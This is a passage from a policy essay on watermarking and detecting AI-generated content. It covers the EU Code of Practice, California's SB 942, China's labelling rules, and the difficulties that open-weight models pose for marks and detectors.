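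For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories must apply at least two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and only in texts longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. According to Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the working group, the drafters discussed that threshold with major providers (comments summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that, so the Code helps the moderator looking for a mass campaign less than it helps the teacher.

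The Code gives providers much less choice of method than Knott and colleagues wanted. They had said that logs of a model's output deserved more attention, but under the Code logs are optional and never sufficient alone. Detectors for unmarked content, which the Code calls forensic, are also optional, because the drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. A provider therefore could not comply just by licensing a good statistical detector. The Florida results support this restriction, since the Act requires robustness as well as accuracy, though it may look harsh in light of the Chicago study. Signatories may replace the two layers with another marking technique if they can prove it works at least as well.

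The Code's testing requirements come close to the proposal's. Before putting a system on the market, and regularly afterwards, signatories must measure their detector's error rate on varied samples, using data not used in training as far as possible. They must report how accuracy varies with the length and kind of content, though the reliability measure does not mention groups of writers. They must also test the marks against paraphrasing, repeated translation, screenshots and deliberate attacks. But the Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories use internal ones, and consulting independent experts is optional. The authorities can review the results, though usually after the release.

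The detector must be free, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. If the public may see the content, the public must normally have access to the detector. The main exception is plain text, where signatories may restrict detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. This is because text watermarks are less reliable and a weak result could mislead people. The restriction is supposed to end once better methods become standard.

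That exception is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to people who may encounter the content. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that the Act's promise of clear information is being met "on paper, by detectors most of those people cannot reach". She adds that someone who receives a marked image from a friend learns nothing from the mark itself. Her second objection also applies to Knott and colleagues' proposal, since a detector helps only readers who already doubt the content enough to check it.

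The restriction can still be defended, because people who do not know how rare AI texts are in their own setting will easily misread a flag, and unlimited access would help people evade detection. Schools can also qualify for access, but patients and legal clients cannot.

The Code also addresses the lack of a single tool that works for all models, a problem Knott and colleagues left open. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can route queries to one another's detectors, run a shared detector, or put a readable signpost in the content that names the right detector. A signpost would reduce false positives, because a reader would not have to run twenty detectors, each of which could wrongly flag the content.

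By 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list. They must still obey Article 50(2) for any generative system they offer in the EU, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

### What the public can check

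Anthropic is a useful test case because it released a major model after the duty took effect. In August 2026 it was still planning its tool for detecting text watermarks, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026). In November it released Claude Fable 5.2, whose text carries the watermark, but in early December it still offered text detection only as a private preview. The EU Code permits this, but Knott and colleagues' rule would not.

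OpenAI also restricts its text detector. Google announced its SynthID Detector for text, images, audio and video in May 2025, but first opened it to people on a waiting list, including journalists and researchers. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to ask the Gemini app whether an image carries the SynthID mark. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia among the companies Google is working with to promote trust across platforms. Meta has done less. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, describes only a research demonstration that checks whether Meta AI made an image.

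California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is stricter than the EU Code about public access but covers less. It requires any provider of a generative system with more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free detection tool for images, video and audio. It doesn't cover text, so even in California a parent or patient who receives a suspicious letter has no legal right to a detector for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50(2) took effect. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

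### Did the proposal influence the law?

Knott and colleagues have twice suggested that their proposal influenced the European Parliament's amendments to the draft AI Act. In their October 2023 article they wrote that the amendments made "some reference to our proposal". The amendment they cite says only that generative models should be transparent about the fact that AI produced the content, whereas Knott and colleagues wanted it to mention a workable detector. The dates also fit poorly with their suggestion, because Parliament adopted the amendments on 14 June 2023 and their first report is dated July. Legislators may have seen a draft or heard the idea in conversation, and Knott and colleagues thank Commission officials for useful discussions, but they cite no document that shows the connection.

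In 2024, Knott and Pedreschi claimed more broadly that their proposal and "some allied efforts" had been influential in shaping new rules in the EU and the US. The final text of the AI Act supports this better than the amendment does. It requires detectability and leaves the method open, as they had urged, and Recital 133 mentions logging, which they had promoted as a neglected alternative to watermarks. But many other people were calling for watermarks and labels in 2023, so similar wording is not enough to show that their proposal influenced the Act. The Act also omits their central demand, that detectability be demonstrated before release.

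Pedreschi helped draft the EU Code, which is much firmer evidence of influence, though only on how providers carry out the Act. But the drafters made logs optional and let companies withhold text detectors from the general public, both clear departures from what he and his coauthors had proposed.

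## Applying the rule to open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can add a watermark as it generates each text and log the result. Once a developer publishes the weights, users run the generation software themselves, so they can switch the watermark off, and the developer never sees the output. Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight image model, came with watermarking code that anyone could disable by removing one line.

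A statistical detector works without the user's cooperation, but open weights make it easier to defeat. Knott and colleagues noted in 2024 that any difference a detector finds between human and AI content can be used to train a new generator whose output lacks that difference. Someone with the weights can do that training themselves.

### Four answers from 2023

In their 2023 article, Knott and colleagues accepted that the rule would be harder to enforce for open models, but they gave four reasons to expect it to have some effect anyway.

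They first pointed out that most open models are modified versions of a few well-known ones, citing a study of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. If the developers of those core models comply, the derivatives might inherit the means of detection. That works only if the mark is in the weights and survives the modification. Having so few core models also helps people evade detection, since one person can strip the mark from a popular model and upload the result for everyone else to use.

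Their second answer was that licences could require anyone who modifies a core model to keep it compliant. A company with customers and a legal department will probably follow this term, but a student or an anonymous propagandist probably won't, and the developer is unlikely to find out. California's SB 942 similarly requires a large provider that licenses its system to make the licensee keep the system's hidden disclosures working, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled them. Revocation gives the provider grounds to sue but doesn't remove the licensee's copy of the model.

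Knott and colleagues also suggested making the compliance code hard to remove by obfuscating it, which means rewriting it to do the same job but be very hard to understand. Goldwasser and Rothblum, whose 2007 work they cite, define a good obfuscation as one that reveals no more than any other program of similar size with the same function. This is the weakest of Knott and colleagues' answers, because a user can avoid the watermarking code without understanding it. The weights are a file of numbers, and free software will run them without the developer's code. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide the weights as well, but then nobody could study or adapt the model, and allowing that is much of the reason for publishing it.

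Finally, they argued that any open model with many users will be visible to the authorities. The argument is strong for identifiable developers and websites, but weaker for copies already downloaded. A regulator who finds a non-compliant model after a million downloads can stop further downloads but cannot recall the existing copies. Knott and colleagues conceded that small groups, such as state-sponsored ones, would be hard to find and would ignore the law anyway, and left these groups to ordinary policing.

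### Marks trained into the weights

Three of the four answers would be more convincing if a developer could build the watermark into the model, so that it appeared whatever software the user ran. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that this is possible in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They trained models to imitate the output of a watermarked model until they produced the watermark unaided. However, further training (fine-tuning) on ordinary text removed the watermark.

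Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Unremovable Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, added a watermark by changing the model's weights directly. They proved that, under certain assumptions about what an attacker knows, the attacker cannot remove the watermark without ruining the text. They also tried to remove it from two small open models by adding random noise to the weights. By the time detection had fallen to 50%, the text's quality score was 0 out of 100.

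Random noise is a crude attack, though. People who adapt open models fine-tune them, merge the weights of several models, or store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on a cheaper machine. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested existing schemes against such changes and concluded that the watermarks were not durable. This is a more serious problem than deliberate removal because these changes are routine. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write better Finnish may erase its watermark without knowing it had one.

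Work on images followed a similar course. In 2023 researchers at Meta and Inria introduced Stable Signature, which builds a watermark into the part of an image model that produces the final picture. They could identify over 90% of generated images even after cropping them to a tenth of their content, with a false positive rate below one in a million. In 2024 another group removed the watermark by fine-tuning that part of the model, with little loss of image quality.

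A mark in the weights would therefore catch people who download a model and run it unmodified. That may be a large group, since most people who want an essay have no interest in retraining a model. But the mark would be much easier to evade than Knott and colleagues' rule allows.

### How the duty left the EU Code

The drafters of the EU Code at first proposed such a mark. Under *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues in late 2025, signatories that release open-weight models were to encode a mark in the weights during training. Signatories that develop generative models would also have had to provide a means of detecting their output before putting the model on the market. For companies that signed, this was close to the release condition that Pedreschi, one of the drafters, had proposed two years earlier. The draft's glossary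 describes the security of a mark in the weights as "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also receives, at least implicitly, the key to its watermark.

The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 5 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. It removed the open-weight measure and only encouraged model developers to add marks. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues explained that they had made voluntary the parts of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act. They also softened the rule on licences. Signatories must normally forbid users to remove marks, but for a model under a free and open licence they need only mention this in the documentation.

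WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and synthetic media, urged the drafters to restore the measure. It argued that companies' commercial systems would carry marks, while individuals using open weights informally would have no obligation at any point, and that this is where people who spread disinformation deliberately operate. It proposed that the original developer add the mark in training, that people who fine-tune the model preserve it where they could, and that hosting platforms check that the models they distribute still had one. WITNESS conceded that current marks do not fully withstand aggressive fine-tuning or merging, but argued that even imperfect marks add some friction.

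That is a fair answer to the complaint that marks can be removed, but a less convincing one to Gloaguen and colleagues' finding, because someone who fine-tunes a model cannot preserve a mark that the fine-tuning itself destroys. The proposal also depends on later developers being able to test whether the mark is still there.

WITNESS did not get the mandatory measure it sought, because the final Code by Bontcheva and colleagues, published on 10 June 2026, adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Act's marking duty does not cover a model released on its own. Under the European Commission's July guidelines, a complete system, such as a downloadable chatbot, must comply with Article 50 even if it has an open-source licence. A developer who releases only a model does not have to, although the Commission encourages marking where it is proportionate and feasible. Anyone who builds a product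 on the model becomes the provider and must mark the product's output.

The Act has one other provision that could cover the most powerful open-weight models. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must reduce those risks, and the Commission says that marking at the model level may, where appropriate, be part of this. This requirement is much vaguer than a duty to supply a detector.

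Model developers may also sign the Code voluntarily. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, an image-model company that has published weights. It does not include DeepSeek, Hugging Face or Alibaba, which publishes the widely used Qwen models.

### Hosting platforms and Chinese models

California has gone further than the EU in one respect, because it places a duty on the sites that distribute models. Under AB 853, which amended SB 942, a platform that hosts the weights or source code of generative systems for download may not knowingly offer a system that does not put the required disclosures into its output. The rule applies from 1 January 2027. It relies on the visibility of these sites, which Knott and colleagues noted. A few sites handle a large share of downloads and, unlike the people who upload models, are easy to find.

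The rule has two gaps. SB 942 doesn't cover text, so a platform can keep hosting unmarked language models. The word "knowingly" also seems to let a platform host a model whose marks it has never tested. It is also unclear how the rule applies to a file of weights, which adds no disclosures until someone writes software to run it.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are broader in some ways than either law. They require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata, and they forbid people to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so. But the duties fall mainly on companies that provide online services to the public in China and on the platforms that spread the content. Although DeepSeek must label the output of the chatbot it runs there, the rules do not appear to require any mark in a model whose weights it publishes for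 someone in Europe to download and run. This gap matters well beyond China because Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models.

### The call to restrict open release

By 2024 Knott and Pedreschi's group no longer relied on their four answers. In their article that year, Knott and colleagues recommended regulation to stop developers from releasing the weights of new "frontier" models, meaning the best-performing models from the best-resourced companies. They gave two reasons connected with detection: users can copy an open model and remove the code that supports detection, and they can use it to work out how to evade the detectors for other models.

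Knott and Pedreschi sided with Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who had written about the risks of open-sourcing highly capable models, and with David Evan Harris, whose 2023 article called for regulating open models with "no exemptions". Seger's group was concerned with much graver dangers than unlabelled AI-written essays, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Those dangers may justify restricting a frontier model, but that argument has little to do with detection.

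For detection alone, the frontier is an odd cutoff. The group itself had dropped a similar limit in October 2023. People already have copies of many older models that write well enough to deceive, and a ban on new frontier releases would not remove them. The ban would help more with video, where newer models are still visibly better. Its effect on text would grow only as users came to find the older models inadequate.

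The group repeated the recommendation in milder terms in a 2025 essay on the OECD's website, *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*. Its members write of restricting the dissemination of frontier systems and grant that both sides of the debate have interesting arguments. They side with the critics of open weights "if we wish to encourage the emergence of reliable AI content detectors". This condition leaves policymakers to decide how much they value detection.

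### What supporters of open models object to

Supporters of open models warned early on that a requirement like this could act as a ban. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that rules which look neutral can burden open developers more heavily, and gave watermarking as an example. If developers must show that detection survives every current method of evasion, including changes to the weights, no open-weight developer can pass today. For frontier models, Knott and Pedreschi in effect accept the ban. For other models, a regulator could avoid it by testing only the unmodified release. A good statistical detector or a mark in the weights might pass that test, but the test would not show whether altered copies could be detected.

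A second complaint is that the rule would favour large companies. In October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement warning that hasty regulation could concentrate power in AI. Its signatories called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The open-source detectors and state-funded research that Knott and colleagues suggested would help with the expense, and Google has since released its text watermark as open source. But a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot comply however much it spends, because it gives up control of generation. The rule would therefore push developers towards selling access to their models, which lets them keep that control, and small firms that now adapt free models would have to pay for access.

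A licence that forbids one kind of modification conflicts with the AI Act's description of free and open-source release, under which users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the material. The widely accepted Open Source Definition also requires permission to modify. Supporters of the rule can reply that many "open" models, such as Meta's Llama models, already come with restrictions, and that a developer could publish weights under a slightly less open licence. The developer would then lose the open-source label and perhaps some collaborators. The drafters of the EU Code chose to keep the licences intact, so the request to leave marks alone has no contractual force.

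Arguments based on the benefits of openness are harder to answer. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues list faster scientific work, more transparency and less market concentration among these benefits. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, promotes open models on similar grounds. Research on detection has itself benefited, since Kirchenbauer's and Zhang's groups both experimented on open models. The AI Act already exempts systems built solely for research, and developers could give approved researchers access to closed models. But each company would then decide who may look for faults in its detector.

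Kapoor and colleagues also ask critics to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They point out that people who run disinformation campaigns usually have more trouble spreading their material than producing it. Open models also added little marginal risk of cheating in schools in 2023, when a student could get an unmarked essay from ChatGPT. Once the main commercial services watermark their text, an open model can give students unmarked essays that those services do not, so its marginal risk rises as a result of the services' compliance with the rule.

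Determined abusers will use unmarked models whatever the law requires. Knott and colleagues never denied this, but replied that most people use a few popular systems, so detectors for those systems would cover most AI content. Suppose that 90% of AI-generated texts come from marked services, whose detectors catch 95% of them, and the rest come from unmarked models. The detectors then catch about 86% of all AI-generated texts. But if people who mean to deceive use unmarked models for 60% of their texts, the detectors catch only 38% of the deceptive texts, and paraphrasing can lower that figure further.

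Convenience largely determines how many casual users join the determined ones. Running a good model at home still takes some skill and a fairly powerful computer. A website that runs the model for them and serves customers in the EU must mark its output even if the model's developer did not. A student in Europe who wants unmarked text must therefore run the model themselves, find a site that ignores the law, or rewrite a chatbot's marked output.
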